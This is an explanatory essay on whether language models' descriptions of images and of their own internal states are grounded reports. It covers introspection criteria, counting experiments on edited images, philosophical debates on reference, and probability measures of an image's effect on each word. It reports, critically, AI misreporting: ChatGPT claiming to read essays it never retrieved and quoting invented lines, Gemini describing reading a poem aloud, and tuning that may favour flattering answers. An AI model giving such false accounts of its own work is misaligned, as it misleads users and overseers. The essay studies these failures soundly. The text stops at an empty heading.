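# Whether language models' descriptions of images and of their own internal states are grounded reports

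## What makes a description a report

Much of the text that language models produce describes things, such as a photograph a user uploads, a scene the user asks the model to imagine, or what is happening inside the model while it answers. A description is any text about how something is, whatever produced it. A grounded report is a description that is about its object and would have been different if the object had been different. Reading a description is usually not enough to tell whether it is a grounded report.

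Take the sentence "the scan shows a nodule in the left lung". A radiologist can write it after looking at the scan. Someone who has never seen the scan can write it as a guess, because the question was "which lung is the nodule in?" and left is as good an answer as right. A third person can write it by reciting a phrase that turns up in a great many radiology reports. Suppose that there is in fact a nodule in the left lung. All three people have then written the same true words, but only the radiologist has made a report, since the other two would have written the same sentence about a healthy lung. (How a word like "nodule" comes to refer to anything at all is a further question, on which philosophers disagree.)

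### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one, picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes radiology reports and people's accounts of their own thoughts, so a model can produce either kind of sentence just because such sentences are common.

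The model computes the scores from the input through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer and each position in the text, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers usually use "internal state" to mean these activations. They find out what an activation contains by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from it, such as whether the animal in a picture has four legs or five. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether the model uses it to answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how far the probe's prediction and the model's answer each move toward the new leg count after someone edits the picture.

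Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to determine what a model says about itself. A vision-language model accepts both images and text. It converts an image into activations and processes them together with the activations for the words. It still writes its answer one token at a time, and a common phrase can still be likely even when it doesn't match the image.

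### Lindsey's four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the most explicit standard for reports of internal states. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote four criteria for experiments that plant a known concept in a running model and then ask the model about it.

The simplest requirement for a report is accuracy, which means that the description has to match the state. Models' descriptions of themselves are often inaccurate. They attribute knowledge to the model that it lacks, and they can be wrong about how it did a calculation.

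The second criterion, grounding, requires the description to depend causally on the aspect it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of an ungrounded description is a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model", after the network design behind most current language models. The model says this because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own architecture. A model with a different design would presumably say the same thing after the same training.

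Internality requires that the state reach the description through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. Suppose an experimenter pushes a model's activations toward one topic, so that the model keeps bringing it up. After a few sentences, the model may remark that it seems obsessed. The remark is accurate and depends on the push, but anyone who read the transcript could have made it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt Lindsey's criteria in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They rule out this possibility by taking the model's answer from its scores for the first output token, before it has written anything.

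Lindsey's last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires an internal state that represents another internal state of the same system, such as a representation of "a thought about love" in addition to a representation of love. This criterion is meant to exclude a case that arguably passes the first three tests. An experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about and, at the same moment, stimulates neurons that drive it to say "love". The model answers, "I am thinking about love." The opening words are the natural way to begin an answer to that question, and the stimulation forced the final word. Before that word, the model had registered nothing about its own state.

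This is by far the hardest criterion to test, and Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated it directly. Researchers can test it indirectly by asking the model a question whose answer does not follow from the planted concept alone. For example, a push toward "love" does not obviously help a model decide whether to say yes or no when asked if it notices an unexpected thought. But the intervention may simply make the model more likely to say yes. Zou and colleagues therefore avoid yes-or-no questions and ask which of ten labelled positions in the text the experimenter altered.

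A single answer can also be only partly a report. One model Lindsey tested correctly identified a planted concept, then added that it seemed "overly intense". Lindsey treats the identification as grounded and the remark about intensity as possible confabulation, which is a plausible description produced without access to the thing described.

Other researchers require less. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a self-report introspection if it is accurate (their term is "faithful") and grounded, and leave out the other two conditions. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, likewise ask only that the report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the state. Their preferred example is temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each next token is. They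 told Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 that it had such a setting and asked whether the value was high or low. When the value was low, the model cited the consistency of its recent replies and correctly answered that it was relatively low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this kind of inference as minimal introspection. It fails Lindsey's internality condition because the model worked from its own output. The answer could still be a grounded report of the temperature, but the evidence from that one prompt is weak, because at a high setting the model answered the same question with a muddled denial that it had any such parameter.

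### What carries over to pictures

Accuracy and grounding apply unchanged to descriptions of pictures, but the other two criteria don't apply. A vision-language model can write out each leg it finds before answering "five", even though the picture then affects the answer through the model's own text. The model also doesn't need to represent its own state, because its task is only to translate what the picture evokes into words. The model that said "love" might therefore describe a valentine well. Descriptions of pictures also don't raise the problem of privileged access, meaning information about a model's state that nobody could recover from its input or visible output alone. Anyone can look at the picture, and an experimenter can change it and know exactly what changed.

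Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, did this with 554 pairs of images. Each pair has an ordinary image and a version of it with an altered number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen vision-language models answered correctly on 91.6% of the ordinary images and 49.5% of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count for that kind of thing. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

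A correct answer about an ordinary rabbit is poor evidence that a model has counted ears, because texts about rabbits give the same count as the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* reports a starker result for a smaller model. Across 197 pairs of normal and edited images, it answered correctly on 138 normal images and only 6 edited ones, and in 131 of the 138 cases it kept its original answer after the edit. Those 131 correct answers described the number of parts accurately but were not grounded in the number shown.

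Such a model still uses the picture, though. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the name of the subject in the question with a generic word, such as "animal" for "parrot", the results hardly changed, so the models must have been recognising the parrot by sight. Their answers depended on the kind of animal in the picture and much less on how many parts it had. They still got about half the altered images right, where habit alone would have given the wrong number. This is why a grounded description has to depend on the particular feature it describes. "This dog has four legs" may be grounded with respect to the dog but not the number of legs.

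The philosopher David Lewis had drawn the same distinction for human sight. In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980), he imagines a blind man with electrodes in his brain and a light meter on his head. Whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough, the electrodes give him the visual experience of one particular landscape. By chance, that landscape is in front of him. The scene causes his experience and the experience matches the scene, but he does not see, because any other scene that was bright enough would have produced the same experience. According to Lewis, the case lacks a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence, in which different scenes would produce correspondingly different experiences.

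Lewis does not require the process to work often. In another of his cases, a prosthetic eye has a loose wire and produces only splotches most of the time, but the wearer sees while the wire touches its contact. A hallucination could also match the scene by chance for a long time and still be a hallucination. A success rate alone, high or low, therefore doesn't settle whether descriptions are grounded.

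### Accurate or not, grounded or not

Since the two properties are independent, there are four cases.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | A model answers "four legs" for an ordinary dog and would answer "five" if someone edited in a fifth. | A pressure gauge always reads ten units too high, but its needle moves with the pressure. |
| **Ungrounded** | A model calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to, and it is one. | Gemini says that it read its poem aloud while revising it, in an example from Comșa and Shanahan. |

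A gauge that always reads ten too high is still useful to anyone who knows the error, because they can subtract ten. Lewis considers a similar case in vision, where a person's experience systematically fails to match the scene but the person has learned to infer the scene from it. He can't decide whether that person sees.

Something similar may have happened in language models. Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices on behalf of invented characters, for instance between washing machines that differed in noise and price. They generated each character's preferences at random, so the models could not infer them from common sense, and later asked the models how much weight each attribute carried. Two mid-sized models chose well, yet their stated weights correlated negatively with the weights that their choices implied. If the statements had no connection to the learned preferences,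 the correlation should average out near zero. A clearly negative correlation suggests that information about the preferences did reach the statements, but with the sign reversed. However, a correlation is weaker evidence of dependence than an intervention would be.

Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem is far from a good report. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, ending with reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the rhythm, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attributed the account to mimicry of the many human writers who describe their work this way.

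A single answer is rarely enough to place a description in the table. The answer "four legs" for a normal dog could belong in either row. The usual test is to change the object and ask again. If the dog now has five legs and the answer is still "four", the first answer was probably not a report of the number of legs.

### People have the same problem

Psychologists met this difficulty long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby in a shop were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played any part. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then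 had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. The students tended to explain that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, not by consulting a memory of the process. These judgments are often right, so people can give a correct explanation without introspection. In one experiment, readers of a job application judged the candidate's intelligence and then said how various facts about her had affected that judgment. Their answers correlated at 0.94 with the real effects. People who had not read the application, and only estimated how such facts would sway someone, reached 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a correct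 self-report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an outside observer could say from a general description of the situation. This test for privileged access applies to a model as readily as to a person.

Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism about people's introspection now seems overstated. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they conceded that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asks about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the decision process itself. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested the process more directly. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then stated how much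 weight they had given each attribute. The stated weights correlated with those implied by their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Observers who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less well. People therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's own test, at least for deliberate choices in a controlled setting.

The choice-blindness experiments are a more dramatic case of explanation without access. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. People reported the swap at the time in only 13% of those trials. In the rest, they mostly went along and gave reasons. According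 to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, some of those reasons referred to features that only the swapped-in face had, which cannot have been reasons for the original choice.

Whether people fail to notice the swap is now less certain. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the experiment with photographs and another with faces, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not participants said anything, and participants often admitted afterwards that they had noticed and kept quiet, so silence is poor evidence that someone missed the swap. Even when participants noticed, their explanations weren't reports, because a person who knowingly gives reasons for a choice they never made isn't reporting their actual reasons.

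## Whether a model's words can be about anything

If a radiologist writes "there is a nodule in the left lung" before opening the scan, she is guessing, but her sentence is still true or false of that patient's lung. She would have written the same about anyone else's, so the sentence refers to the lung without causally depending on it. A grounded report needs both reference and causal dependence. Philosophers also use the word "grounding" when they ask whether a language model's words refer to anything. They call whatever makes a word or an internal state be about something in the world "referential grounding".

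### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Many AI programs of the time manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads the learner only to more characters, never to a horse or a river. The dictionary has meaning only for people who can already read it, and Harnad argued that a program's symbols likewise have meaning only for the people who interpret them. He proposed connecting the symbols to sensory representations, which he expected neural networks to supply.

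Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. They defined "form" as anything observable about language, such as marks or bytes, and "meaning" as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. It can send a suitable reply to a message about coconuts, but it has only encountered the signal for "coconut" among other signals and has nothing to connect it to a fruit. Any meaning in the reply seems to come from the castaway who reads it.

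Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to reveal its lack of understanding when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, drop that prediction from their version of the story because language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the octopus might converse perfectly and still mean nothing, so no test of its replies could show whether it means anything.

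The octopus fails in a second way, which is easy to confuse with the first. If a castaway asks whether there is smoke over the other island, the octopus's answer won't depend on the smoke, because it has only the cable to go on. An English speaker at the cut end of the cable would have the same problem, but their words would certainly refer to smoke. Conversely, a machine with a camera might give answers that varied with the smoke even though its words referred to nothing.

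### Two conditions for reference

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than with traditional symbols. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the characters in Harnad's dictionary. But the similarity of the vector for "dog" to other vectors doesn't obviously connect it to actual dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

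"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that researchers have confused the debate by using "grounding" for five different relations. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "football" to the movement of kicking. Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". In communicative grounding, two speakers work out a shared understanding of what they are saying. Epistemic grounding connects a program to a store of facts, such as the one the medical program MYCIN used to diagnose blood infections.

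Only referential grounding connects representations to the world. The other kinds connect one representation to another without explaining how either comes to be about anything, so Harnad's sensory representations don't solve his problem. (Logical words such as "and" may be an exception, because their meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words.) Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts this step but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

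Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must use that information. Second, the state must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. The second condition matters because a representation has to be capable of error. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't have the function of carrying that information, so it can't be wrong about fire.

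The second condition makes error possible. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood helped past animals survive, which is why hearts still exist. A heart that stops pumping has therefore malfunctioned. Similarly, evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex for detecting edges. Because that is their function, these neurons misrepresent the scene when some drawings make them fire where there is no edge.

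Language models meet the first condition indirectly. People see dogs and write about them, and models learn from the writing. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and rely on a similar chain of testimony to think about it, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

The second condition is harder to meet. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model succeeds if it predicts the next token, whether or not the text is true. Later, preference tuning can introduce another standard. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the raters judge only by truth, training favours internal states that help produce true answers by carrying information about the subject. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the states the function of carrying that information.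 The model may still say false things, but these now count as misrepresentations, like the edge that isn't there.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite evidence that non-expert raters often prefer a response that convincingly supports a mistaken user. Preference tuning may therefore select partly for states that track what people believe or want to hear. The problem is worse for descriptions of internal states. A rater can look up the capital of France, but can at best judge whether a model's claim to have noticed a thought about love sounds right. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are correct about how functions arise, ordinary preference tuning does little to give any part of a model the function of tracking the model's own states. Training that scored self-descriptions against measured facts about the model could do better.

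Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that preference tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's words have meaning, since it isn't what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's internal states have content is a separate question from how impressive its output is. Fairly simple organisms have internal states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any.

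Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone is sometimes enough for a model's words to be about something. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody told it the rules or showed it a board, but its activations came to encode which squares were empty and which held the current player's or the opponent's pieces. When researchers edited the activations to switch a piece's side, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Keeping track of the board helps to predict the moves, so training plausibly selected for it. But Othello has fixed rules and a small world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work for general language models only in limited domains.

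If representation requires a history, two models with identical parameters can differ in whether their states represent anything. Suppose someone fills an untrained model with random parameters that happen to match a trained chatbot's exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the duplicate's states would represent nothing, because nothing selected them. Yet the duplicate would respond to any input as the original does, and no experiment on the two models could tell them apart. So if content depends on history, experiments on a model's behaviour or activations can't establish by themselves that its states have content. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues for an alternative to functions defined by history.

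### Whether pictures help

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that access to images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things in the world. They discuss CLIP, a model with one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for captions. Training makes the vectors of an image and its own caption more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. Success in this training depends only on matching images with captions, so they doubt that it selects for states with the function of tracking the world. A text-only chatbot might therefore refer to dogs while CLIP, which has processed many photographs of dogs, might not.

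Some vision-language models may still refer. Those that answer questions about pictures, such as Flamingo and LLaVA, typically connect an image encoder to an existing language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the combination inherits whatever reference the language model already had. In their view, adding images neither contributes to that reference nor removes it.

Their doubt about CLIP is also open to question. If people routinely captioned photographs of foxes as "dog", CLIP would learn to match foxes with "dog", and its training would never count this as a mistake. To that extent, the training selects for matching captions, whether or not they are accurate. But preference tuning has the same weakness, because raters who shared a false belief would reward answers that repeated it. If raters' judgments are close enough to the truth to select for states that track the truth, captions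 are presumably close enough to what is in the photographs to select for states that track that.

The Othello argument supports the same conclusion. Othello-GPT benefited from tracking the board because the board constrains the moves. An image and its caption match because someone photographed and described the same scene, so CLIP should benefit from tracking the scene.

At most, though, training on captions selects for tracking what people mention. A caption may mention a dog and a beach but rarely gives the number of the dog's legs, so learning to match captions favours tracking dogs much more than tracking how many legs they have. This may be one reason the models in Alzahrani and colleagues' study recognised animals but often miscounted their parts, although those models also had other training.

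In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer robotics models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting than models that merely receive pixels. Developers train these robotics models on images, language and records of actions. Some internal states persist because they help the model choose actions that succeed, and whether an action succeeds depends on what happens in the world, not only on what somebody wrote about it.

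### Reference through other people's words

Many philosophers think that a word can refer to something even if the speaker knows very little about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who disagree with them. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel was the one who proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong. She got the name from people who used it for Peano, and that seems to be enough for her to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can refer with its words because it, too, gets them from people who used them to refer.

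Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, agrees that reference can pass through text in this way, but argues that it doesn't consist of a single link between a word and a thing. People use "Paris" when talking about the capital of France, the Louvre or the attacks of 2015, and they have to distinguish the city from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organised pattern of uses, contrasts, inferences and corrections a referential profile. Two speakers may have quite different memories of Paris and still understand each other, because their profiles overlap enough for them to identify the same city and correct each other's mistakes about it.

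A language model has no memories of Paris, but the text it learns from contains traces of all these uses. Rhee describes how training turns them into numerical relations. Suppose a model is given the text "Paris is the capital of" and assigns "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1, and the next word is "France". For each candidate, training subtracts 1 from the model's probability if the candidate was correct and 0 if it was not, which gives −0.4 for "France" and 0.1 for "Texas". Training then adjusts the parameters to move the scores in the opposite direction, raising the score for "France" and lowering the scores for "Texas" and all the other wrong candidates. Over many sentences, these adjustments make the model's response to "Paris" depend on the surrounding words. For example, the activation for "Paris" after a mention of the Louvre differs from the one after a mention of Texas.

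The strongest evidence Rhee cites comes from experiments that change these internal structures. Anthropic researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model's text kept returning to the bridge. The name reaches the model as several tokens, so the model must have combined them into something that behaves like a representation of one particular bridge. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, inherited from human language, without perceiving or understanding as people do.

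The experiment shows that the model uses the pattern, but not that the pattern is about the bridge rather than about how people write about the bridge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point with an imaginary language that has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would plausibly have the same parameters and write the same sentences. The parameters alone therefore can't make "Paris" refer to Paris. Rhee can accept this, because Rhee also says that reference comes from human practice, not mathematics. But then the word refers to either city because of its history, and the profile explains only how a model tells the two cities apart.

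Pictures weaken the argument from the imaginary language. If "dog" meant teapot in that language, its speakers would write "dog" under photographs of teapots, and a model that learned from their photographs and captions would end up with different parameters. Images can rule out interpretations that text leaves open, so they may matter more for reference than Coelho Mollo and Millière allow. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably remain unconvinced, since they say that such a network only processes numbers and has no way of knowing whether these encode language, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.

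### Meaning supplied by readers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's positive argument for their view begins with ambiguity. Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone around her assumes she means the baseball bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must help determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to language in general. Sounds and marks could mean anything, and a speaker needs at least an implicit intention to use them according to one set of conventions. They argue that language models have no such intentions and that their output therefore has no meaning.

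Part of their case is mistaken, because they say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Only the starting vector is the same. Later layers change it according to the surrounding words, as in Rhee's example of "Paris". This doesn't answer the more general objection, because a difference between two activations doesn't by itself make one of them about an animal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a related worry, that without stable intentions to communicate, a model's sentences might have no determinate meaning. It also suggests that feedback during fine-tuning can connect a model's output to real states of affairs.

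Hattiangadi and Schoubye then have to explain why the output seems meaningful and why people learn from it. They adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. Someone who finds the trail will automatically read it as if an English speaker had written it, even if she knows about the ant. They call the result ersatz meaning, and they think readers supply it for language models as well. Ersatz meaning can still be useful, because a reader who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets the reply that bats can, will pick the interpretation that makes sense and may learn something true.

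Stone and Stojnić take the opposite view without attributing intentions or minds to chatbots. They distinguish what a sentence means from what, if anything, the chatbot means by it. Their main example is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that complaints about such fabrication already assume that the sentences have their ordinary meanings, since a meaningless string couldn't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the sentences are false only as people naturally interpret them. But if an established language can give a sentence its meaning, as Grindrod also argues, the ant is a poor comparison, because its trail has no connection to English, while a chatbot's sentences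 come from training on an enormous amount of it.

### Information, content and assertion

A thermometer carries information about the temperature because its reading depends on the temperature. One reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post objected that a thermometer does this without understanding anything, and that more complicated causes don't change this in principle. Another pointed out that engineers also select the internal states of simple automatic controllers, such as those in ovens, because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept both points. They claim only that some of a model's states have content, meaning that these states represent the world as being a certain way and can misrepresent it, and not that the model understands anything. Their theory might well imply that an oven controller's states have a little content too.

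Asserting something takes more than producing words with content. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. The second requirement is there because assertion is a social practice with norms. A radiologist who invents a finding, for example, may have to answer for it to the patient. Butlin and Viebahn argue that models with only pre-training fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but fail the second. A developer can retrain a model that makes things up, but retraining doesn't let the patient hold the model to account.

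An AI system can still produce assertions on a person's behalf, which Butlin and Viebahn call proxy assertions. For example, if a hospital sends out a model's description of a scan as the hospital's own finding, the hospital plausibly makes the assertion. Schlangen (2025) sets a higher standard, arguing in a keynote talk that only persons can assert, so chatbots produce only "loose talk".

A chatbot can play a character such as a pirate or a detective, and its usual helpful assistant is arguably a character too. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with chatbots as make-believe. When Gemini wrote that it had read its poem aloud, the sentence may have described a fictional poet rather than the model. It would then be a poor report about Gemini, but words produced in make-believe can still causally depend on real things. An actor playing a doctor could look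 at a real scan and say, in character, that there is a nodule in the left lung. The line would depend on the scan even though the actor asserted nothing.

These views have different implications for what a report would need.

| View | Where the content comes from | What a report would need |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Internal states that training selected for tracking the world | Information and content |
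| Rhee | Human uses of language, which training turns into numerical relations | Information and content |
| Stone and Stojnić | The existing language | Information, since the sentence already has content |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The reader, by pretending that a speaker wrote the text | Information from the model and content from the reader |
| Butlin and Viebahn | A descriptive function, which fine-tuning may provide | Assertion, if reporting is a kind of asserting |

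A grounded report needs information and content, but it doesn't have to be an assertion. Comșa and Shanahan's causal criterion for self-reports doesn't require assertion either. So even someone who thinks readers supply all the meaning can interpret a description in the usual way and test whether it depends on the picture.

Descriptions of internal states are harder to interpret. If a word gets its reference from human use, "thought" refers to something people have, and it isn't clear what it would refer to in a model. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien" and not match human concepts. If an experimenter plants the concept of love in a model and the model says it notices a thought about love, the experimenter can check the word "love" against the planted concept but has no comparable way to check the word "thought".

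## How a picture becomes a sentence and how the sentence is scored

Suppose a user asks a vision-language model to describe a photograph of a kitchen table with a plate, a knife, a fork and a salt shaker shaped like a giraffe. If the model is openly available, researchers can follow the photograph through every step of the computation and measure how much it affected each word of the description.

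### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projection and a language model. The encoder divides the photograph into a grid of square patches. A photograph 336 pixels square, divided into patches 14 pixels square, has 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder, which is often the image network from CLIP, computes a vector for each patch. It also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch on the fork's handle can carry information about the rest of the fork and the table around it.

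The language model can't use these vectors directly, because it learned to work with vectors for words. The projection, a much smaller network, converts them into vectors that the language model can process, called image tokens. Some projections produce one image token per patch, while others condense all the patches into a few dozen tokens. An image token occupies a position in the sequence as a word does, but it doesn't have to correspond to any particular word.

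The language model then processes the image tokens and the user's question through a mechanism called attention. Before each new word, it computes a weight for every image token, every word of the question and every word it has already written. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the model takes from each position. The model repeats this in every layer, where several "attention heads" work in parallel with different weights. When the next word is "fork", one might hope that some heads put most of their weight on the patches showing the fork. After the last layer, the model converts its scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary into probabilities and picks one, as it does for any other text.

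### Where the language prior enters

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) describes the usual way of adding images to an existing language model. Developers first train only the projection, on images with captions, and leave the image encoder and language model unchanged. Then they train the projection and the language model together on questions and answers about images. Common sense is enough to answer some of these questions, so the model can learn to answer them without using the image.

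The finished model can still write fluently without any image tokens. Its language prior is what it would write from the text alone. If the description so far reads "a plate with a knife and", the next word is probably "fork" whether or not there is a fork in the photograph. The prior also depends on the user's question, because "What colour is the fork?" implies that there is one, and on everything the model has already written. Once it has mentioned a kitchen, it is more likely to mention a sink.

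Earlier captioning programs had this problem too. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues studied object hallucination, in which a description names an object that is not in the picture. One program wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture without a fork. To find the source of such errors, the researchers trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For this picture, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text model's first guess was "fork". The captioning programs that hallucinated more also tended to make the mistakes a text model would make.

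### How much the picture changes each word

Researchers can estimate the picture's contribution to a word by running the same model twice on the same text, once with the image and once without. They then calculate

log p(word | image, text) − log p(word | text),

where p(word | image, text) is the probability of the word given both the image and the text so far. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A positive value means that the picture made the word more likely, and a negative value means that the picture made it less likely. The probabilities below are invented for the photograph of the kitchen table.

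| Next words | With the image | Without the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fork" | 0.62 | 0.58 | ln(0.62 / 0.58) ≈ 0.07 nats |
| "giraffe-shaped shaker" | 0.30 | 0.0001 | ln(0.30 / 0.0001) ≈ 8 nats |

Both descriptions are true. The photograph made "giraffe-shaped shaker" 3,000 times as likely but raised the probability of "fork" by only about 7%. The model would probably still have written "fork" without the photograph, so a word can be true of a picture even when the picture had almost no effect on the model's choice of that word.

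But a low value doesn't prove that the model would have written "fork" about a table without one. Since no probability can exceed 1, a word that has a probability of 0.58 without the picture can gain at most ln(1 / 0.58) ≈ 0.54 nats from it, even if the model recognises every fork. The same model might give "fork" a probability of 0.05 if the photograph showed only a plate and a knife. The measure compares the word's probability with and without the picture, but grounding depends on what the model would write about a different picture.

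A high value can also be misleading, because a photograph of a five-legged dog may make "four legs" much more likely simply by showing a dog.

The result also depends on what "without the image" means. In *BTS*, Shin (2026) removes the image tokens, while Lee and Hwang blur the image until it gives no useful cues. Strictly, p(word | text) should be an average over all the pictures that might accompany the text, and Shin notes that running a model without an image only approximates this. In *Look Before You Commit* (2026), 83% of tokens were more likely with the correct image than with the image blocked, but only 59% were more likely with the correct image than with an unrelated one.

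Lee and Hwang calculated the measure for the words in correct answers, using an early training stage of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. "Black" gained 6.08 nats from the image in one case and "white" gained 3.59, while "a" gained 0.03 and "of" 0.01. They also paired one answer, "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", with different images. The average gain per token was 0.92 with the matching photograph, 0.41 with a cat that wasn't white and −0.52 with a dog. The image of the wrong cat still supported much of the sentence, so an average over a whole description can hide one ungrounded word.

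Shin tested whether the measure could identify wrong answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" When a right and a wrong answer from LLaVA-1.5 are picked at random, the wrong one has the lower value about 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Look Before You Commit* reports that the gain from the image also predicts correct answers to multiple-choice questions, even after accounting for the model's confidence. The measure therefore helps identify errors, but it is far from a reliable test of a single answer.

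### Long descriptions and fading attention

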